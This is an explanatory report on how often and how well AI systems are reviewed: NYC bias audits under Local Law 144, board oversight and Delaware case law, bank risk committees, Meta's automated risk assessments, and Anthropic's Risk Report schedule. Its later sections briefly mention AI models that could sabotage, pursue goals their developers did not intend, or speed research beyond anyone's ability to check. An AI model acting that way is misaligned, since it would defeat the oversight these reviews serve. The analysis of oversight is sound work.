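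Parliament later passed a motion calling for a compulsory "algorithm APK", named after the periodic inspection that Dutch cars must pass. In a 2024 Tweede Kamer debate, one member doubted the idea, arguing that the fraud algorithms of the tax authority, UWV, Rotterdam and the student finance agency had clearly been unlawful under existing rules, so more rules might just add bureaucracy. A periodic inspection could still help by finding such breaches earlier, provided the inspectors can stop a system from being used, a power that the three yearly audits don't give the Court.

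### New York City's AI governance

The New York State Comptroller, who audits New York City from outside, examined how the city governs AI as a whole. The first audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police and the departments for education, buildings and children's services. It described "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies had to report some of their AI tools every year but had no rules on how to use them.

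In 2023, the comptroller recommended that the city adopt a common framework for AI, identify gaps in its policies and put policies in place to close them. The city published a plan with 37 actions in October 2023, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025).

The follow-up report, published in August 2026, rated all three recommendations "partially implemented". The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun developing a risk assessment process. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had not yet set requirements for approving tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. Agencies reported their own tools, and risk assessments were voluntary.

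A city can complete many actions in a plan without requiring anyone to assess a tool before using it. After three years, the city had mostly finished the work that does not restrict agencies, such as definitions, guidance and a committee. That work may have to come first, but most of the steps that could stop or change a system were still missing.

The city council has gone further than the auditors could by passing laws that require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must analyse the city's algorithmic tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. It was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing else about the office's work. The city's earlier algorithms office, which Mayor Adams closed, had a staff of one or two.

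In 2025 New York State's comptroller examined four state agencies and called central guidance and oversight of their AI inadequate, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

### A yearly audit for hiring tools

Local Law 144, the city's law on automated hiring tools, instead created a public audit just for AI, with its own yearly deadline.

An independent auditor tests the tool for bias by race and sex, and calculates an impact ratio for each group:

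impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other discrimination laws would apply. The lawmakers hoped that applicants would avoid unfair employers and that employers would respond by choosing fairer tools.

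That requires applicants to see the results. Among the 391 employers in *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues found 18 audits and only 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. A missing audit doesn't prove a breach, and the city keeps no central collection of audits, so the investigators may have missed some.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. In theory, fines for one violation can reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that the researchers suspect lawyers may advise companies to ignore the law rather than publish evidence that someone could use against them. Almost all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, as one would expect if employers published mainly favourable audits.

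Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for more audit reports. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 (52%) with a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool and so not needed a second audit. Checking for repeat audits is difficult because employers or auditors sometimes replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

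A new report didn't always involve a new examination, either. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. Others used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, including randomly generated scores in one case. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can rely on an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to one group:

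lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%. If it selected them, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The share falls to 28% if the people with missing information resemble the other applicants.

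### Who checks the bias audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025 and called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. When auditors called the city's hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material.

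All 32 companies had published something, so neither count covers employers that posted no audit. The department also used neither its formal workbook for such reviews nor the help available from the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department didn't routinely monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, as the law requires. If a company fails to file its annual accounts, someone who needs them will soon ask for them, but nobody depends on a bias audit in that way. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

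The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and monitoring of the yearly requirement. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though with so few complaints it had little basis for judging.

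The department's record gives some reason to expect it to keep the promises it did make. After an earlier audit of how it enforced paid sick leave, it carried out 19 of 21 recommendations, and the other two no longer applied, according to the New York City Comptroller.

The law may have changed some decisions even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether. This would be a strong effect but not clearly a good one, because employers who give up a tool go back to human screening, and no law requires them to publish how biased that screening is.

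### Audits inside companies and banks

Companies can also commission audits of their own AI. Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI ethics. In *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), they concluded that the main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large organisation: applying the same standards across highly independent units, deciding which systems the audit should cover, explaining it to staff and measuring its effect. The Dutch and New York auditors met several of the same problems, which suggests that they aren't specific to the public sector. But the study covers only one company, which chose to be audited, and it can't show whether the audit made AstraZeneca's AI safer.

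Banks have much more experience, because they have long used statistical models to decide on loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of these models. It asked banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if necessary. It also asked them to have each model validated by people who had not developed it and who had enough expertise and influence to challenge it.

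Bank examiners visit regularly and can ask to see this work, so the review has the follow-up that Local Law 144 lacks. Yearly review is a burden, though, especially for a small bank with simple models that rarely change. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model annually, and that they could base the frequency on each model's risk. This saves effort where models are stable, but the banks themselves judge which of their models are risky, as Dutch ministries do with their AI.

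### Auditing a frontier AI developer

An auditor of a frontier AI developer would face most of these problems, and the product would change faster. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its models from theft and how it makes safety decisions.

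For this, auditors would need to interview staff and see the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and internal decisions. Most outside assessments now rely on public information and products. Developers that grant more access usually negotiate each contract separately, and they can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what becomes public.

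The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors largely depend on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers, and want the leading ones to reach the second level soon, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a company determined to deceive its auditors could succeed even if they were thorough.

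Brundage and colleagues propose both scheduled and event-triggered reviews. They would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review, and automated monitoring would track things that can change from day to day. Each conclusion would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer do. A Local Law 144 audit, by contrast, remains valid for a year even if the supplier replaces the model a week later.

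Auditors would also have to be independent of the companies that usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and want other ways of paying for audits. They also propose a body, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, to inspect AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. New York's experience supports this idea, since an audit with randomly generated scores could meet the city's requirement.

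The plan is largely untested, and several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from it. Developers would also need a reason to agree to audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of their contracts, with the strictest requirements for health and defence, and require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks.

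## Do boards and risk committees review AI regularly, and does it reduce risk?

More boards now discuss AI, but many have no fixed schedule for it, and there is little evidence that these discussions make a company's AI safer. Among 80 of the largest US companies, 40% reported in 2025 that a board committee oversaw AI, up from 11% a year earlier. In a late 2025 survey, 26% of directors and executives said their board discussed AI at every meeting. Judges in Delaware have let shareholders sue directors who had no routine for overseeing a critical safety risk, but by May 2026 none had ruled on the oversight of AI. The best evidence on whether risk committees work comes from banks and is mixed. Banks with powerful risk managers had smaller extreme losses, but a law that forced banks to set up risk committees had no detectable effect on their risk.

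### What companies disclose

Before its annual meeting, a US listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which includes a description of how its board works. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) covers the proxy statements and annual reports of the 80 Fortune 100 companies that had filed both by 31 July 2025. Of these companies, 32 (40%) had a committee in charge of AI.

The most common choice was the audit committee, which mainly oversees the company's accounts and auditors. It was responsible for AI at 21% of the companies, while 25% had assigned AI to another committee, such as technology or governance, and some had used both. EY found that the other committees tended to describe their work on AI more fully. Their charters, which set out what each committee must do, also more often included AI, making the duty harder to drop when the committee gets a new chair.

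The companies chose to disclose this, so some of the increase may come from boards that already oversaw AI and began to mention it. The filings also give little evidence of whether the committees actually oversee AI. Only 9% of the companies, or about seven, wrote anything about how often managers report to the board on AI. For cybersecurity the figure was 99%, up from 44% in 2019, though many of those companies just used words like "regularly". Disclosure about AI may improve in the same way.

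Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, got a similar result for the S&P 100, another list of large US companies. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), 54% of them disclosed in 2025 that the board or a committee oversaw AI. Of those, 63% (34% of all the companies) named a committee.

### What directors say they do

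Surveys can reach boards that disclose nothing, but the results depend heavily on the question. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, 146 respondents reported which of 13 AI oversight activities their boards had performed.

| Activity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% |
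| Set aside time in committee meetings | 49% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% |
| Had an audit done of where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Set metrics for managers' reports | 6% |
| Set up a technology committee to oversee AI | 6% |

NACD's *Top Board Priorities* (2025), the press release for the survey, calls AI "a routine topic" for over 60% of boards and says this is more than double the 2023 figure. But the two figures come from different questions. In April 2023, 28% of respondents said AI featured regularly in board conversations (NACD, 2023). The 2025 question didn't mention regularity or set a time limit, so a board that had discussed AI once would count. Boards' attention to AI has almost certainly grown since 2023, but these figures can't show by how much.

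Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance asked how often boards and their committees discuss AI. The respondents were mostly corporate secretaries and company lawyers, who often help prepare board agendas and so should know what is on them. In Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), 59% of the 56 who answered said AI came up on an ad hoc or as-needed basis, up from 37% in 2023. Over the same period, the share whose board and committees had never had AI on an agenda fell from 44% to 9%. Much of the growth in attention has therefore been in occasional discussions. None of the largest companies had AI on the agenda of every regular board meeting, compared with 13% of the medium-sized ones, but with so few respondents that gap may be due to chance.

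More of these boards hear about AI strategy than about AI risk. Of 50 respondents, 88% said the board or a committee regularly received updates on AI strategy, 56% said it received information on AI risks, and 18% an inventory of the AI in use. Without an inventory, directors can't tell which systems managers have left out of a review.

A board has too little time to examine AI systems itself. If it spends 20 minutes on AI at each of six meetings a year and the company uses 60 systems, it has two minutes a year for each. It can realistically check only whether managers review the systems properly and what they do about the results. To do that, it needs figures on how many reviews were completed and what effect they had. The 6% of boards with metrics for managers' reports are the most likely to get these figures.

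Boards outside the United States seem to be in a similar position. In Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, a survey of 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda. The figure in the previous survey was 45% (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025).

### Do boards that discuss AI more often do better?

The consulting firm Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and senior executives worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 for *The Board's AI Moment* (2026). When asked, "To what extent is the board integrating AI into its oversight agenda?", 26% said AI was a regular topic at every meeting. Protiviti acknowledges that some may have been thinking only of the full board, in which case the figure misses boards that leave AI to a committee.

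Among respondents who saw a high return on their organisation's AI spending, 63% said the board discussed AI at every meeting, compared with 13% of those who saw a low return. Protiviti recommends that every board make AI a standing agenda item.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that frequent discussion raises returns. A company that earns a lot from AI has more to discuss, so the returns may have come first. The type of company also matters, since AI was on every agenda for 55% of technology, media and telecommunications boards and for four in ten boards of large organisations. These companies may have more AI expertise and more money to spend on AI. Finally, the same person rated the returns and described the agenda, and someone enthusiastic about AI may overstate both.

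Even if board discussion did raise returns, that would not show that it reduces harm, because an algorithm that rejects job applicants unfairly can still save its owner money. Protiviti also asked what boards should cover over the next year. Only 8% of respondents with high returns ranked the framework for governing AI first, compared with 15% of those with low returns, while 32% of the high-return group put strategy first. Protiviti thinks this is probably because the more advanced companies already have a framework. But these rankings mean that a board with AI on every agenda may spend most of that time on growth and competitors.

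The survey suggests that experience makes people more aware of the risks. Of respondents at the most advanced organisations, 56% called concerns about managing AI risk a main obstacle to getting value from AI, compared with 20% at beginner organisations. Managers who report few worries about AI to their board may not have used it much.

### Ice cream and aircraft in court

Directors also have a legal reason to schedule reviews of serious risks. Many large US companies are registered in Delaware, whose courts decide what directors owe shareholders. Since the 1996 Caremark case, shareholders of these companies can sue directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee it. This applies if the directors never made a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

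For years such claims rarely succeeded. That changed with a case about Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. Mintz's *Three Things to Learn from Delaware Supreme Court's Opinion* (2019) recounts that a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people in 2015, after years of food safety problems. A shareholder sued. According to the law firm Troutman, the complaint described a board with no food safety committee, no process that required managers to keep it informed, and no schedule for considering food safety. The minutes recorded no regular discussion of it.

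The lower court dismissed *Marchand v. Barnhill* because it thought these facts cast doubt on how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, not on whether the company had one. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2019. According to JD Supra, it held that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal rules on monitoring food safety did not show that the board itself monitored anything. If directors make no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue central to the business, a court can infer that they did not act in good faith. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors Oversight Obligations on Mission Critical Subjects* treats this inference as the core of the ruling.

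Two years later, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the shareholders' claims survived in 2021 because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. The two sides then settled for a set of reforms and $237.5 million, paid to the company.

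Both rulings came before a trial, when a judge has to assume that the shareholders' account of the facts is true and decides only whether the case can continue. Neither found that the directors had done anything wrong. But the prospect of a trial or an expensive settlement already gives a board good reason to put safety on the agenda.

### Boeing with a safety committee

Boeing's reforms gave its board the routines it had previously lacked. In January 2024, after those routines had been in place for about two years, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, and the injuries were minor. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case.

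| | Blue Bell before the outbreak | Boeing before the 2021 ruling | Boeing, 2022 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for product safety | None | None | At least 23 meetings |
| Regular safety reports to the board | None | None | At every board meeting |
| Court's decision | Case could continue | Case could continue | Case dismissed |

The ruling in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes these routines in unusual detail. The safety committee consisted of independent directors with extensive relevant expertise and met about nine times a year. Its papers included a register of safety and quality risks and reports on recent incidents, and it was supposed to hear about a serious incident within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. A separate safety organisation inside the company reported to the committee. The audit committee also received a yearly report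 on compliance risks.

Some of these reports led to action. The board knew that Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, was supplying defective parts, and in October 2023 it approved a $100 million investment to give Spirit the cash to keep operating. Managers also regularly told the directors about repairs to faulty parts, debris left in aircraft and work done out of order on the production line, and about their efforts to reduce each problem. Less than three months after the investment, the door plug came off because of poor manufacturing.

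Completion was high, and the reviews changed at least one big decision, but they did not prevent a dangerous failure. They may have prevented others, but nobody knows how many defects there would have been under the old arrangements. A board can fund a supplier and question production targets, but it is too far from the factory floor to check whether someone has refitted a part.

Zurn rejected the shareholders' argument that the reports themselves were warnings the board had ignored. To count as a red flag, a report must reach the directors, clearly signal illegality or serious damage to the company, and be closely connected to the harm that follows. The directors must also have consciously ignored it. Much of what Boeing's board received had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. If the shareholders had won, companies would have had a reason to tell their directors less, because every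 frank report could have become evidence against them.

The ruling doesn't show that Boeing's oversight was good, since a board can be careless without acting in bad faith. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, notes that even gross negligence is not enough for liability. A company's legal protection therefore comes mostly from having a committee, a schedule and good minutes. Debevoise advises boards to record who is responsible for each risk and how they responded. This is sensible, but such records can exist without much scrutiny behind them, as Power warned about audits.

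### Does the duty extend to AI?

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A Delaware decision reported that month involved AI, but it was about misleading investors over what a product could do (*Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

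The duty extends beyond product safety. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a case in which the court let claims proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings who allegedly ignored clear signs of sexual misconduct at work. Meta's shareholders sued its directors and officers for $8 billion over the company's handling of users' privacy. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, this was perhaps the first claim of its kind against a public company's director to reach trial, in July 2025. The case settled on the second day, so the judge never ruled on how well the board had overseen privacy.

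By the reasoning in Marchand, the duty should be strongest where AI is as central to a company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A maker of self-driving cars would have trouble explaining why its board never discussed whether the software was safe. An insurer would have no such trouble if it used AI to summarise meetings, but the case would be less clear if it used AI to reject claims. Whether specific laws cover a use of AI also matters, because a warning of illegality is one of the two things that can count as a red flag, and many uses of AI have few specific rules.

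Even a broad reading of the duty would leave much of the harm from AI uncovered. Shareholders bring these cases over damage to the company. A faulty hiring tool may deny thousands of applicants a fair chance at no cost to the company, and unless it breaks the law, shareholders have little reason to complain.

### Did risk committees make banks safer?

Researchers can study how risk committees affect banks because banks have had these committees for longer and publish their losses. Two notable studies reach different conclusions.

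Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and had high pay relative to the chief executive, which they took as a sign of influence. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and met more often than other banks' risk committees.

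Banks that had scored high before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on their worst days. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, other things being equal.

The banks chose their own risk managers, which weakens this evidence. A cautious chief executive may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the bank would have been safer even without the risk officer. Measuring the index a year before the outcome helps rule out that losses changed the index, but it doesn't remove this problem.

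Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, got around it by studying banks that had no choice. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Some already complied and others had to change, which allows a comparison:

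effect = change in risk at banks that had to add a committee − change in risk at other banks

If a measure of risk falls from 10 to 7 at the banks that had to add a committee, and from 9 to 6 at the others, the estimated effect is zero because both fell by three points. Looking only at the first group would credit the committees with an improvement that probably came from the recovering economy or other new rules. The researchers also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, because these should be alike in most other ways. They found no evidence that either the committees or the risk officers reduced risk.

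Selection may explain the difference between the two studies. If cautious banks choose strong risk functions, the first study would find a link even if the functions achieved nothing, and the second would correctly find no effect.

But the studies also measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli looked at whether the risk officer had influence and whether the committee was active. Dodd-Frank could require a bank to have a committee but could not make the bank listen to it. A bank that adds a committee only to comply can give it little information and ignore its advice, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan would expect. So both results could be right if powerful risk functions reduce risk and those created only to comply do not.

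A real benefit may also not have shown up because a good risk manager is most valuable in a crisis, and the years after 2010 were calmer. Other parts of Dodd-Frank were changing banks' behaviour at the same time, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

No comparable study exists for AI committees, and one would be harder to do because there is no agreed measure of AI losses. The bank evidence is a reason not to assume that a company is safer because it discloses a committee, as 40% of EY's sample did. Better indicators are whether the person responsible for AI risk is senior enough to stop a project, and whether the committee meets often and includes members who understand the subject.

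### Automated reviews at Meta

Boards depend on reviews by the company's own staff, and a company can change those reviews without changing anything at board level. In May 2025, NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of new features. Until then, human reviewers had largely decided whether a feature might violate privacy, harm children or help spread misleading content, and it could not reach users without their approval.

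Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system then gives an instant decision that identifies the risks and sets requirements, and the team itself confirms that it has met them before launch. Human review would no longer be the default, although a team could ask for it.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that it still used human expertise for new and complex issues. The aim was to speed up decisions, which is reasonable for a company that changes its products constantly. Automation could also spare experts the kind of trivial cases that San Diego's law gave its volunteer board.

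However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises. The automated review is based only on what the team writes in the questionnaire. A team that doesn't recognise a risk, or would rather not mention it, can therefore get quick approval for a project that a sceptical colleague would have questioned.

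Automation could bring the share of reviews completed close to 100%, because an instant review has no queue and nobody gains by skipping it. A board would have to ask how often reviews led a team to change or drop a feature, before and after automation, to find out whether they still had an effect. Meta could also have human reviewers assess a random sample of projects without seeing the system's answers, and report to the board how often they found a serious risk that the system had missed.

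### The audit committee or a new one

A board that wants a committee to oversee AI mainly has to choose between the audit committee and a new one. The audit committee meets on a dependable schedule and already works with internal and external auditors, who can test what managers say. But it is busy, and at 78% of the Fortune 100 companies in EY's study it also oversaw cybersecurity.

Henderson (2026), in *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?*, adds that audit committees may concentrate on technology's risks and neglect its opportunities. Henderson leads EY's work with boards in the Americas and is considering a company's whole AI strategy. For a risk review, that focus on risk is an advantage, as long as the committee has time for AI.

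Dedicated committees are still uncommon. According to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021. Such a committee can go deeper, but it covers technology in general and may not review much risk. In finance, for example, Henderson notes that it is likely to focus on strategy, trends and investment. Its members would then be choosing which AI to buy, and may be reluctant to look for faults in their choices.

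A separate committee can also let the other directors stop paying attention. Henderson describes an industrial company that dissolved its technology committee and moved the topic to the full board to emphasize its importance. PwC similarly argues against leaving AI to one committee and suggests, for instance, that the audit committee cover how the company governs its AI models and the compensation committee cover the effects on staff. This uses expertise the board already has, but some risks, such as a model treating customers unfairly, are not mainly about accounting or staffing, so each committee may assume that another is dealing with them.

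Boeing's arrangement avoided several of these weaknesses. The safety committee had expert members, its own meetings and staff who reported to it, and safety also remained on the agenda of every full board meeting. That takes a lot of directors' time and is probably worthwhile only where AI could kill people or ruin the company. Most other companies could reasonably start with the audit committee, if its charter includes AI, its annual calendar reserves enough time for it, and someone other than the team that runs the systems prepares the report. A company with many high-risk systems will probably outgrow this, and one sign would be that the audit committee keeps postponing the AI item to finish the accounts.

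## Do frontier AI developers keep to their review schedules?

Frontier AI developers have met some of their own review deadlines and missed others, and they can change the dates. Anthropic, which has a detailed timetable, finished one round of tests three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval from three months to six. In 2026 it published its first two Risk Reports 171 days apart, ten days inside its limit. Other developers mostly review a model when they release it, and some have published the results weeks later. xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework by more than three months. California and the EU now set legal deadlines. It is too early to tell whether these make reviews more punctual, but they have already led OpenAI and Anthropic to each write a second framework alongside their voluntary one.

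### Testing by compute and by calendar

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also promised to test them every three months, because a model can improve after its main training through fine-tuning and better tools.

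Effective compute measures how far training has scaled up, counting both extra computing power and more efficient methods:

growth in effective compute = growth in computing power × growth in efficiency

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of the policy, gives an example in which both triple, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If that happened every year, a fourfold increase would take:

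12 × log 4 ÷ log 9 = 7.6 months

Two of the three-month tests would take place before then. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold increase would still take 3.8 months. Testing every three months therefore ensures that a test happens even when progress is slow, and the compute rule leads to an earlier test only when progress is very fast.

In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reviews its first year on this timetable and reports that its most recent round of tests had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Some of the tests still lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and a dangerous model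 can look harmless without them.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This is plausible and fits the experiments Ancona and Chong describe, in which groups with short time limits worked faster but less well. But a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify adding three months. Anthropic could have kept a quick quarterly check and added a thorough one twice a year. It also set the new deadline itself after missing the old one, which a company under an outside regulator could not have done so easily.

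The public knows about the delay only because Anthropic reported it. A developer that does not publish its test dates could run a test months late without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Risk Reports every three to six months

Anthropic next tried a schedule based on model releases. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

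Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy put the main review on a regular schedule. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. The report covers all the models the company has released and some it uses only internally. Each release still gets a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
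| 24 February | Version 3.0 of the policy and the first Risk Report |
| 7 April | Separate risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 revises the rules for analyses between reports |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 lets a report describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier |
| 15 July | Coverage date of the second Risk Report |
| 14 August | Second Risk Report |

The second report was due by 24 August and was on time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives its publication and coverage dates, which are exactly 30 days apart, the most the policy allows. Anthropic had introduced that 30-day allowance only a week before the coverage date. It said this would make it easier to write thorough reports without adding very recent events at short notice.

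That is a sensible reason, since a long report with a moving cut-off date is hard to check. But the allowance also means a model can go longer without being covered. If Anthropic starts using a model the day after the coverage date, the model may not be covered until the next report, which can come up to six months after the current one. That could leave a gap of about seven months, unless the model qualifies for a separate analysis.

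One interval is very little evidence of punctuality. The third report is due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027.

Reviewing on a calendar schedule has already had one clear advantage over reviewing at each release. The August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. A review triggered by a release would never have covered it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company treats unreleased models.

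In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi was sceptical of periodic reports until reading Anthropic's, because it contained a lot of new information that the company did not have to disclose.

### The off-cycle rule

A half-yearly report can come too late for a model that is much more dangerous than the ones before it. The policy therefore also requires an analysis of a single model in two situations:

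1. Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
2. Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Automated research means that AI does the work of AI researchers, which could make progress too fast for anyone to check.

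Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, seems to be an analysis of this kind. It came out six weeks after the first Risk Report. On a purely half-yearly schedule, it might not have been published until August.

Both situations depend on Anthropic's own judgement. The fourfold rule set a numerical threshold, although outsiders could not easily measure effective compute, whereas "significantly" has no number attached. In the second situation, the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when it starts using the model. If it starts using a new model on 1 September and concludes on 1 October that the model is much riskier, the analysis is due by 31 October. If instead it is still undecided in December, it has missed no deadline, even though it has been using the model for three months.

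Anthropic could fix this by setting a deadline for the decision, such as two weeks after a model's first large-scale internal use. It would sometimes have to decide before tests were complete, but it could say so and correct the analysis later, as it did three days after publishing the April document.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. If this involved a riskier model, the off-cycle rule may have required a new analysis before the next regular report. This second-hand summary is not enough evidence to judge whether Anthropic met that deadline.

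### Outside checks on the timetable

In the policy, Anthropic promises to commission an outside review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This would be the most direct test of whether Anthropic keeps to its schedule, but the company doesn't promise to publish the result. Its record of policy changes up to May 2026 mentions an internal check in 2024 but no outside review. As with New York's missing bias audits, outsiders can't tell whether no review has taken place or Anthropic has kept it private.

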